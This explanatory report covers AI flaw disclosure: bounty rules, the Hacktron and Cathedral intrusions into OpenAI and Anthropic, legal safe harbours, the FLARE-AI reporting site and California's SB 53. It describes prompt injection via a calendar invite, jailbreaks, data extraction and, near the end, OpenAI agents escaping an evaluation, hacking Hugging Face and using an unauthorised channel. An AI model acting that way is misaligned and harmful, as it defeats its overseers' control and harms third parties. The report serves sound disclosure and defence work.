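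Anthropic's security bounty is more open. The company says it supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities, and it promises never to stop them from reporting similar ones to other companies. But it asks them to wait for its written confirmation before publishing, and its policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, unlike Project Zero, which sets a 90-day deadline.

Participants in the jailbreak programme have no such promise. If they find a technique that also works on a competitor's model, the agreement forbids them to share it without Anthropic's consent. This restricts them from warning other companies that may need to know. Anthropic could keep the technique from the public and still let participants report it privately to other developers.

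## Hacktron, Cathedral and legal protection for outside researchers

In autumn 2026 two security firms, Hacktron and Cathedral, revealed that they had broken into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI paid Hacktron a bounty, while Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its bounty rules. Both firms got in through third-party software, which companies' rules and legal promises cover least clearly.

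### Hacktron and OpenAI

Hacktron sells tools that test code for vulnerabilities. In the months before September 2026, its researchers Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini began looking for flaws at companies that build the most capable AI models, according to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026). With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, they found a flaw that affected OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on a program called Discourse, but the model could not turn it into a reliable attack. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, and the researchers used it to build a working attack overnight.

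From the forum, the researchers used a weakness in OpenAI's own login system to get into the accounts of people who had signed in there, including several OpenAI employees. One employee's account for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had access to the company's internal code. To prove they had reached the code, the researchers had Codex propose a harmless change to it, and then stopped. They said they had avoided looking at sensitive information. Kanchwala reported in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that they went from their first look to the internal code in less than 72 hours and spent under $3,000 on AI.

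OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after receiving the report and paid Hacktron $6,500 on 1 September, according to The Hacker News. Hacktron published its account on 13 September, and CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* brought it to a wider audience five days later.

OpenAI said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". Its bounty did not cover testing the forum. The flaw behind the forum attack also affected dozens of other large online services, so the work that OpenAI did not reward may have been more useful to everyone else.

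### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and companies. Its founders include former members of DOGE, the government cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk. Tangermann (2026) put the Musk link in the headline of *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. The story was public by 26 October, when Chowdhary (2026) reported it in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

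*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) gives a fuller account. It is a Chinese summary of a Washington Post story based on a draft of Cathedral's report. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bounty programme. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying to break Anthropic's own software and failed. It then turned to commercial programs that Anthropic, like many companies, uses for sales and administration. Cathedral's AI agents got in through these in under 12 hours and reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and internal chats about advanced AI models.

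Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected programs until their makers confirmed a fix, and informed federal officials. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the models themselves, and that it had found no sign that anyone else had used the same route.

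In its draft, Cathedral described the findings as a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the bounty rules, and had not disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible.

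The Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, to review the draft. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. Connecting outside programs to internal systems is risky for every company, he said, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His assessment does not settle whether Cathedral behaved properly while finding the problem.

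### How the two cases compare with the rules

Hacktron went outside OpenAI's scope, as OpenAI itself said. A 2024 version of the rules that OpenAI published on the bounty platform Bugcrowd authorises testing "in compliance with this policy", so a tester who leaves the scope may lose that authorisation. OpenAI could have refused to pay or treated the attack on the forum as an intrusion, but it rewarded the part of the work that concerned its own login system.

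That was a sensible choice, because Hacktron reached the login flaw through the forum. A tester who respected the scope might never have found the flaw, but the scope would not have stopped a criminal. OpenAI's early bounty invited reports about connections to third-party services, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. But a rule that covers the connection and excludes the service it leads to is hard to apply when an attack crosses both.

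Cathedral's position is less certain. Anthropic's security bounty covers its own code and infrastructure. A sales program belongs to the company that makes it, although the records inside belong to Anthropic. The program was out of scope on a narrow reading of the policy, but on a broad reading Cathedral was testing how well Anthropic protected its own data. It is unclear which rule Anthropic believes Cathedral broke, or whether it paid Cathedral anything.

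What both firms did after they got in also matters. Under CISA's standard, testers should do no more than confirm the flaw, and under OpenAI's rules they should also avoid violating privacy, disrupting systems or destroying data. Hacktron intruded on employees just by entering their accounts. It could have stopped there and reported the login flaw, but OpenAI might then not have learned that one staff account gave access to its internal code. The harmless change was a fairly restrained way to prove it.

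Cathedral reached more sensitive material. Its draft described salary details and chats, so a person or an agent must have seen enough of them to recognise what they were. They may have glanced at a few file names or read hundreds of messages. AI agents make it harder to limit how much is read, because they can open many records before the people running them have looked at one. Neither company has published the logs that would show whether Cathedral kept to the minimum.

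Anthropic's most serious accusation is that Cathedral did not disclose all its activity. A company that doesn't know what a tester touched has to assume the worst, and it can't reliably tell employees or customers whether anyone saw their information. Anthropic also noticed the intrusion before Cathedral reported it, but this is weaker evidence of bad faith. If agents need only hours to get in, a company with good monitoring will often notice them before their operators have written a report.

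OpenAI asks reporters to keep a vulnerability confidential while it works on a fix, and then agrees a timetable for disclosure with them. Hacktron published after the fix and the payment, consistent with that policy, though it is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to the date. Anthropic had closed the route before the Cathedral story appeared, so the publicity probably added little risk for anyone. It is unclear whether Anthropic had given the written confirmation that it asks researchers to wait for.

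Both stories involve commercial interests. A $6,500 bounty is little money for three specialists, and the publicity was probably worth much more to a firm that sells security tools. People familiar with Cathedral's work told the Post that it had wanted to highlight the security problems of leading American AI developers, a message that also helps to sell its products. Anthropic had reason to play down an embarrassing intrusion. These interests are a reason to want someone else to check both sides' accounts, though they don't make either account false.

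### OpenAI's new bounties and partnerships

Within days of the Cathedral story, OpenAI hired the firm, announcing on 2 November that Cathedral's researchers would join OpenAI's own staff in using its models to attack its defences. Four days later, OpenAI announced a partnership with Hacktron to test how securely its systems connect to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). This work is close to the weakness Hacktron had exploited in the summer.

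A contract solves some problems that a public bounty leaves open, because the company can give permission in advance, agree on how far the testers may go, and ask its suppliers to consent. But the company also picks the testers and usually has more control over what they publish. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and wanted Cathedral's skills, so its decision to work with Cathedral doesn't show that Anthropic's accusations were wrong.

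OpenAI also raised its security bounties at the start of November. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reported that the top reward had already risen from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. Few reports earn the maximum, and the new scheme does more to reward ordinary findings. According to Pogorelec, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical vulnerabilities more than quadrupled on average. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, or more if OpenAI considers it exceptional.

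OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports, has a loyalty scheme with five tiers, and plans short campaigns that pay extra for testing new features. The new payment ranges apply to reports that were still waiting for a decision. OpenAI also promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. Hacktron did not qualify because it had been paid about a month too early.

The earlier rewards could be low even for reports that OpenAI considered urgent. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT that exposed one user's personal and health information to another. The report received Bugcrowd's top priority rating and a $2,000 reward only after reviewers reopened it. Uzonyi blames part of the trouble on a problem peculiar to language models, which is that reviewers have to work out whether the private details a chatbot produces are leaked or made up.

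OpenAI's bonus for quality rewards a reliable demonstration of when an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage it would do. This helps its engineers, but it also gives testers a financial reason to go further into a system than CISA advises. OpenAI could reduce the conflict by letting testers keep the bonus if they report their initial access and then ask permission to continue.

### Computer-crime law

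A researcher who breaks into a system without permission may be committing a crime, whatever the motive. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibits obtaining information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The owner can also sue if the intrusion costs at least $5,000 in a year. The cost of investigating counts towards that sum, so a company that hires specialists to investigate can reach it quickly.

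The US Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to the information and had only misused it. The decision makes it harder to treat every breach of a website's terms as a crime, though the court left open whether a contract or policy alone can set the limits of access.

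In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must act solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, avoid harming people, and use the results mainly to improve security. Someone who looks for vulnerabilities to extort the owner does not qualify. The policy guides how prosecutors use their discretion, so the department can change it. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing.

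The risk therefore depends largely on what a researcher is testing. Entering an OpenAI employee's account without permission is the kind of act the 1986 law was written for, so Hacktron needed OpenAI either to authorise its work or to refrain from legal action. Someone who uses their own account to ask a chatbot thousands of questions about job applicants is much safer, because the company has let them use the chatbot, even if its terms forbid that use. But the Justice Department's policy refers to security flaws, so a study of bias may fall outside the one official assurance researchers have.

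### Copyright law and the refusal of 2024

Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act, even if the researcher copied nothing.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. Good-faith security research has had one since 2015. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a similar exemption to study bias, harmful output and other failures of generative AI. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported protection for this kind of work.

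The Copyright Office recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian refused it. The office accepted that the research mattered, but was not convinced that Section 1201 was preventing it. The applicants had described account bans, limits on the number of questions, and restrictive terms of service. These obstacles exist because AI companies run their models on their own computers and decide who may use them. An exemption from a rule against breaking digital locks would not require a company to keep a researcher's account open.

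That reasoning partly helps researchers, because if the main obstacles are not copyright locks, most testing through ordinary prompts probably doesn't break one either. But a court could disagree, and an explicit exemption would have given a university's lawyers something firm to rely on. The next exemptions are due in October 2027.

### Account bans

A company can usually stop a researcher without going to court by closing their account. Many AI companies' terms forbid users to bypass safeguards or provoke prohibited output, which researchers have to do to test those safeguards. Automatic monitoring also makes accidental bans likely, since a researcher and a person with bad intentions may type the same prompt.

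Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its image generator reproduced scenes from copyrighted films. When he opened new accounts to continue, it banned those too. For a researcher without an institution's backing, a ban can end a project. It may also cut them off from a tool they need for their ordinary work, so the threat alone can discourage testing.

A ban is also easier for a company than a lawsuit. To collect damages, the company has to persuade a judge and risk bad publicity, but it can suspend an account in seconds without giving reasons. The public then never learns what the researcher would have found.

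### The proposal for two safe harbours

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which Southen co-wrote with Longpre, Kapoor and others, proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people for good-faith research into the safety and trustworthiness of its models, provided they followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such research. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

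The legal promise resembles the one that software companies have long made to security researchers. The paper proposes extending it to research on subjects such as bias, false information and harmful output. It also argues that a company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, because the company has a stake in the decision.

The technical promise is harder to keep, since a company has to recognise researchers among millions of users. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that companies could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers and vouch for their accounts. Alternatively, companies could set up a prompt, independent appeal for people who believed they had lost access because of their research. Several companies already gave selected researchers special access, but when companies choose the researchers, they can exclude the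 critics they fear most.

Relying on universities would also exclude people who have nobody to vouch for them, including most of the hackers who tested OLMo at DEF CON and the users who complained about Twitter's photo previews. Anyone can appeal, but an appeal helps only after the company has interrupted the work. Using both methods would be better than using either alone.

Neither promise would give researchers access to unreleased models or a model's internal workings. The promises would protect only the testing that a determined outsider can already do, so they are easy for companies to adopt but can't replace the deeper testing that companies arrange by contract.

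Longpre and colleagues discussed legal protection again in a 2025 paper on reporting AI flaws, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Some companies have done more than others to provide it, and most of the policies Piao and colleagues read offered no safe harbour.

### HackerOne's standard promise

In January 2026 HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that companies can add to their policies. HackerOne already had similar wording for conventional security research, but testers could not be sure that it covered studies of a model's behaviour.

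A company that adopts the new text agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. It also waives any terms of service that forbid the research, and promises to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. Standard wording means that researchers don't have to interpret a different promise from each company and small companies don't have to draft their own.

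The wording applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, because no company can authorize attacks on someone else's systems. It would therefore have given Hacktron little protection for its attack on the forum software, or Cathedral for its attack on the programs Anthropic bought from suppliers. A company could partly extend the protection by asking its main suppliers which tests they would accept on their products, and listing those products in its own policy.

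### Whether attackers could claim protection

Companies worry that a safe harbour would also protect attackers. Someone caught inside a system could claim to be a researcher, and people trying to misuse a chatbot could call their harmful prompts tests. A company might then hesitate to ban or sue them.

Under the 2024 proposal, protection depends on what people do, and somebody judges this afterwards. An intruder who copies a customer list and demands money has broken the rules, whatever they call themselves, and so has someone who finds a flaw and sells it. Serious criminals are unlikely to wait for a company's permission, so refusing it mostly deters people who care about the law.

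A company can also defend itself while it finds out who it is dealing with. Anthropic cut off Cathedral's access on the day it noticed the activity. A legal safe harbour would not have prevented this, because it is a promise about how the company will treat the researcher later.

The worry is more serious for jailbreaks. A person who gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon still has the explanation even if they are later found to have acted in bad faith, so it makes sense to check people before they start, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their biology programmes. The case for checking people first is much weaker for a study of bias, since a biased answer about job applicants gives the tester nothing dangerous.

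Anthropic's security policy lets Anthropic alone decide whether a researcher followed its rules, so a researcher can lose legal protection because the company they have embarrassed says they broke them. An independent reviewer with access to both sides' logs could check what Cathedral's agents opened and whether the firm reported all of it.

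## FLARE-AI: reporting one flaw to many developers

Legal protection makes it safer to report a flaw, but a researcher who finds one that affects several companies' models still has to work out which companies those are and write to each one. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a website that opened as a demonstration in July 2026, is meant to let the researcher send one report to all of them.

### Flaws that companies share

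One well-known example is the extraction of training data, the text from which a model learns, which can include personal details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a way to make ChatGPT stop acting like a chatbot and repeat its training data at 150 times the usual rate. They designed this trick for ChatGPT, but other models had the same underlying weakness, and the researchers used older techniques to extract training data from LLaMA, Falcon and several open-source models. A report to OpenAI alone would not have warned the developers of those models.

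Flaws in one AI model often appear in others because developers train their models on similar data or build them in similar ways, as the researcher Ruth Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025).

Even a researcher who contacts every company may get little response. Nicholas Boucher and colleagues at Cambridge University found a weakness in how language software handles text encoding, the codes computers use to store characters. A sentence can look normal but contain invisible or lookalike characters, so a program reads something different from what a person sees. An attacker could use this to hide abuse from a filter or corrupt a translation.

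The group reported the flaw to four suppliers of large language-processing systems, according to *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. At first only Google acted, though the group later heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. Boucher (2024) writes in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* that more than two years after the report, virtually nothing had changed except at Google, whose translation software now resisted some but not all of the attacks.

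The same researchers reported a closely related weakness to 19 makers of software development tools, and most of those affected took action. Boucher suggests several reasons for the difference. Retraining a large model takes time and money, data scientists are less used to issuing urgent fixes than programmers are, and journalists paid less attention to the language systems. A company's security and language teams may also each expect the other to deal with the problem.

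How the group reported the flaws may also have mattered. The researchers sent several of the reports to the toolmakers through formal bounty programmes, but wrote to people they knew of at the language companies because they assumed that such a flaw would be out of scope.

Responses to shared flaws still vary widely. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that lets an eavesdropper learn about encrypted chats without breaking the encryption. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced defences, other providers had declined to, and several had not answered repeated messages. Publication may have put those providers' users at greater risk, but waiting longer would have left them without a warning.

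In another case, the security company LayerX found that a web page's custom font could make an AI assistant and its user see different text. Only Microsoft moved to fix this, according to SC Media. Google and many others called it out of scope because the attack depended too heavily on deceiving the user.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) gives a more encouraging example. In May 2026 a researcher named Green reported a flaw in how major providers handle the reasoning a model produces before it answers. According to Green, the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. A second team then extracted 182 passwords and other credentials from publicly available reasoning data and sent the providers a full technical account. All of them acknowledged the report, and the attack stopped working. The leaked passwords probably made the report harder to dismiss,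 though some providers may already have been working on a fix.

### Where AI flaws fit badly

Software security already has organisations and databases for problems that affect more than one company. One of these organisations, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), has begun to handle AI too. In 2025 it published a single notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, about weaknesses in several companies' chatbots. One of the two jailbreaks worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok.

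But CERT/CC's process is for security vulnerabilities, so it is less suited to a flaw like a chatbot giving women worse career advice. Longpre and colleagues found in interviews for FLARE-AI that AI researchers are also less likely than software security experts to have heard of it.

Bounties can also discourage researchers from using a coordinator. Boucher's group sent reports to several bounty programmes before it discovered CERT/CC, where it could have reported once and answered questions in one place. But as far as Boucher knew, no major company paid bounties for reports made that way. A researcher who wants to be paid therefore has reason to file separate reports with the companies that offer bounties, and the others may not hear of the flaw in time to fix it. Boucher recommends that bounty programmes reward shared reports too.

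The CVE list gives each publicly known vulnerability a standard number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and MITRE, an American non-profit, settles disputes. The system works well for a defect that is present in one version of a program and fixed in a later one.

Many AI models run on the developer's own computers, and users may not be able to tell when the developer changes one. After a change, an outsider may no longer be able to reproduce a flaw or know which version had it. It may also be unclear whether the flaw is still there. A model that used to give a dangerous answer once in 20 attempts and now gives it once in 2,000 is safer but still has the flaw. A CVE number can still suit a flaw in an AI product when the flaw has a clear security effect, as with EchoLeak, which let attackers steal data through Microsoft's assistant.

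The AI Incident Database, by contrast, records harm so that people can learn from it. Piao and colleagues found 1,130 incidents in it up to December 2024. Its editors build each entry from news stories about an event, according to TIME, so a flaw that a researcher finds in testing may never appear there. The database is also public, and when Longpre and colleagues surveyed reporting systems, they found no process for passing its reports to affected companies. It is therefore a poor place to report an unfixed flaw.

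### The 2025 proposal

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed a system for reporting AI flaws. Longpre and Appel summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

First, researchers would use a standard flaw report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists any company policies that the behaviour broke. If the flaw concerned a model's answers, the report should also include how often the bad answers appeared, which would address the difficulty the judges had with single examples at DEF CON.

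Second, each developer would run a disclosure programme that accepted safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security holes. Researchers could report anonymously and still discuss the flaw with the company while it worked on a fix. Many companies offer only an ordinary email address, which is poorly suited to this. The programme would also include a safe harbour.

Third, a new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to everyone who might need to act. For one flaw, they could include the supplier of the training data, the model's developer, the website that hosts the model, and the makers of apps that use it. The finder usually can't identify all of them, because companies often build a model into their products without telling the public. The center would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw private and handle companies' requests for more time.

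The authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, so the proposal had some support within the industry. But even perfect coordination would not have made Boucher's four suppliers fix their systems. A centre of this kind would depend on persuasion, as CERT/CC does, unless a law required companies to cooperate.

### Twelve forms, from seven fields to 53

Several of the same researchers later built FLARE-AI. They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems from AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. The table shows six of them, with a range where the number of questions depends on earlier answers.

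| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, security | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |

The table includes all three systems that allowed anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with one another, even when their models could have the same flaw. They looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so the survey does not cover later changes such as Anthropic's new channel for hacking jailbreaks.

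A shorter form takes less effort to complete but may leave out information the company needs. Developers told the researchers that they need more than a model's name, because the same model can behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. They also need the version, how the reporter accessed the model and, for legal reasons, the country. Most forms either had a box only for the model's name or left the reporter to add the other details as free text. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked whether the flaw was already public, which affects how urgently a company has to act.

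The forms also used different categories of flaw and harm, so a reporter could not simply copy answers from one to another. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

### How FLARE-AI works

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and CERT/CC. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, the final form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows reporters only the questions that apply to their case.

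A reporter begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, whether real or AI-generated?

The first two answers determine the type of report. If the flaw has caused harm, it is an incident report, or a security incident report if someone could also use the flaw maliciously. If the flaw hasn't caused harm, it is a vulnerability report if someone could use the flaw maliciously and a hazard report otherwise. Reporters don't have to know these terms, which security engineers, safety engineers and databases use in different ways.

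If a reporter answers yes to the third question, the ordinary process ends and the website directs them to the proper authorities. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime even when the purpose is to report it, so a reporter who attached it as evidence could break the law. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this.

The six required fields are an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the kind of flaw, a description, the kind of impact, and the time. An early version also required contact details, but the researchers made them optional to allow anonymous reporting. Reporters can also add steps for reproducing the flaw, test results, files, their plans for publication, and the people affected.

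Reporters can also rate the harm to an individual separately from the harm to society. Academics suggested separate ratings because some flaws look minor in a single conversation. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to most of them but a lot of harm across millions of conversations.

The website then produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that software can process it. A company's software could, for example, send a report of a privacy problem to its privacy team. An incident database could import the same file without anyone retyping it. FLARE-AI can also convert reports to the formats that CERT/CC and other organisations use, which partly solves the problem of incompatible forms.

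Finally, the website suggests recipients based on the models named in the report and the kind of flaw. The reporter can change the list, or download the file and send it themselves. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports.

### Sending one flaw through the system

Suppose a researcher finds that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation can make three companies' AI assistants reveal a user's other appointments to whoever sent the invitation. In 50 tests of each assistant, the attack works 34 times on the first, 21 on the second and 6 on the third.

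The researcher knows of no victims, but a stalker could clearly use the flaw, and it does not involve sexual material. These answers make this a vulnerability report. In the required fields, the researcher names all three assistants and chooses prompt injection as the kind of flaw and loss of privacy as the impact. In the optional fields, the researcher adds the test results, an example invitation and a plan to publish in 90 days.

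The website should suggest the three developers and CERT/CC as recipients. It doesn't need to suggest an incident database, because nobody has been hurt yet. If some developers don't accept reports from FLARE-AI, the researcher can email them the same file, which is still quicker than filling in three different forms.

CERT/CC receives the report through VINCE, its platform for coordinating disclosures. Specialists review it and, if they think it justified, contact the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They also look for other products with the same weakness. They might find that a travel app uses the second company's model and has inherited the flaw, which the researcher could not have known. CERT/CC could then issue a CVE number and a public notice, so that users of all four products learn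 about the problem.

The third company might still refuse the report, because the attack worked on its assistant only 12% of the time and some companies exclude flaws that researchers can't reliably reproduce. FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw, but each company that receives one applies its own rules. Reports of bias face a bigger obstacle. If the researcher had found that the assistants suggested lower salaries to women, most of the companies receiving the report would have had no programme for dealing with it.

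### Uptake and the risk of leaks

FLARE-AI currently does less than its design allows. At launch, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the website delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other recipients, it produced a list and a file to download. The team was still working on the remaining connections.

There is also no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. The trials with security researchers found confusing terms and missing options but were not designed to measure what happens after someone sends a report. A fair test would take similar flaws reported through FLARE-AI and through companies' own forms, and compare how many affected companies fixed each one and how quickly. Longpre and colleagues list such an evaluation as future work.

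FLARE-AI depends on companies choosing to take part. Those that do get clearer reports and may learn of flaws first found in a competitor's model. But they also get more work, and the developer of a small model may not have the staff to connect its systems to FLARE-AI. Bounties could be an obstacle, as they were for CERT/CC, unless companies agree to pay for reports that reach them through a shared route.

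In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, a WIRED article (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's bias bounty, also says that a reporting scheme needs credible organisations behind it and that recipients could face a flood of reports, many of them minor. Making reports easier to send could worsen the flood, especially since one click can add a dozen recipients. Security researchers who tested FLARE-AI warned about duplicates that differ only slightly in wording, and suggested software that recognises reports with the same meaning.

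Sending a report to more people also makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking an unfixed flaw, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. An attacker who got the report would have instructions that worked on several companies' products. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally and by letting the reporter choose who receives them. Its design also allows developers to receive the full technical details while incident databases receive only what is safe to publish.

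Keeping a flaw secret is also risky, because an attacker may find it independently and use it against companies that nobody warned. Sharing is therefore easiest to justify when the recipient can fix the flaw or protect users from it. Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak might first tell a few developers and a coordinator, then tell everyone else after it is fixed.

Someone also has to set a common publication date. If one company announces its fix early, attackers can work out the flaw and exploit it in the other companies' products. The centre proposed in 2025 would have managed this, but FLARE-AI only passes on the reporter's own plan. CERT/CC can coordinate the date for security vulnerabilities, but flaws such as bias have no obvious coordinator.

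The US government may take on part of this role. Three members of the House of Representatives consulted members of the FLARE-AI group before introducing the U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on 18 June 2026. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already runs a national database of software vulnerabilities, to set up a reporting programme for AI. House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* lists common definitions, technical standards and a national database of AI flaws among its aims. This could give a shared system the official backing that Chowdhury thinks it needs, but participation would be voluntary for companies.

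## California and the European Union: legal duties to receive reports

FLARE-AI and the reporting channels at AI companies are voluntary. California and the European Union (EU) now legally require some AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but this duty to report what they know does not require anyone to listen to an outsider who has noticed something the company missed.

### California's reporting rules

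The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

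- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

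A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that this definition leaves out disinformation, sexism and racism. Most user complaints about Twitter's photo previews or Microsoft's image generator would therefore not qualify.

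SB 53 also requires Cal OES to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The portal is running, and Cal OES invites the public and developers to use it confidentially on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law requires the form to cover the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model, which an outsider often won't know.

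California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" reports from the public. It has to accept a report from the public but can leave it unread, and the law sets no deadline for a reply. Cal OES does not state on its page how many reports it has received. Starting in January 2027, it must publish anonymised totals each year, but only for incidents it has reviewed, so unread reports from the public would not be counted. The reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law.

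Developers have a weaker duty to outsiders. When they release a new model, they must publish a way for people to contact them, but they don't have to answer. Employees who assess these risks at a large developer get an anonymous internal reporting channel, monthly updates on the investigation, and protection from retaliation. Outside researchers still depend mainly on companies' promises for legal protection.

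SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework doesn't have to include a promise to investigate outside reports, but a developer could strengthen outsiders' position by adding one. The attorney general could then seek up to $1 million for each violation of that promise.

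Outside information matters because California has no routine way to check what developers tell it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

### The Hugging Face attack and the limits of SB 53

The law's first major test came when OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" whether the attack met that threshold.

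Both positions are understandable. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, so the remaining possibility is the fourth kind of incident, deception that defeats a developer's controls. The agents did communicate through an unauthorised channel, but it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI and whether a hacking test counts as a test designed to provoke such deception.

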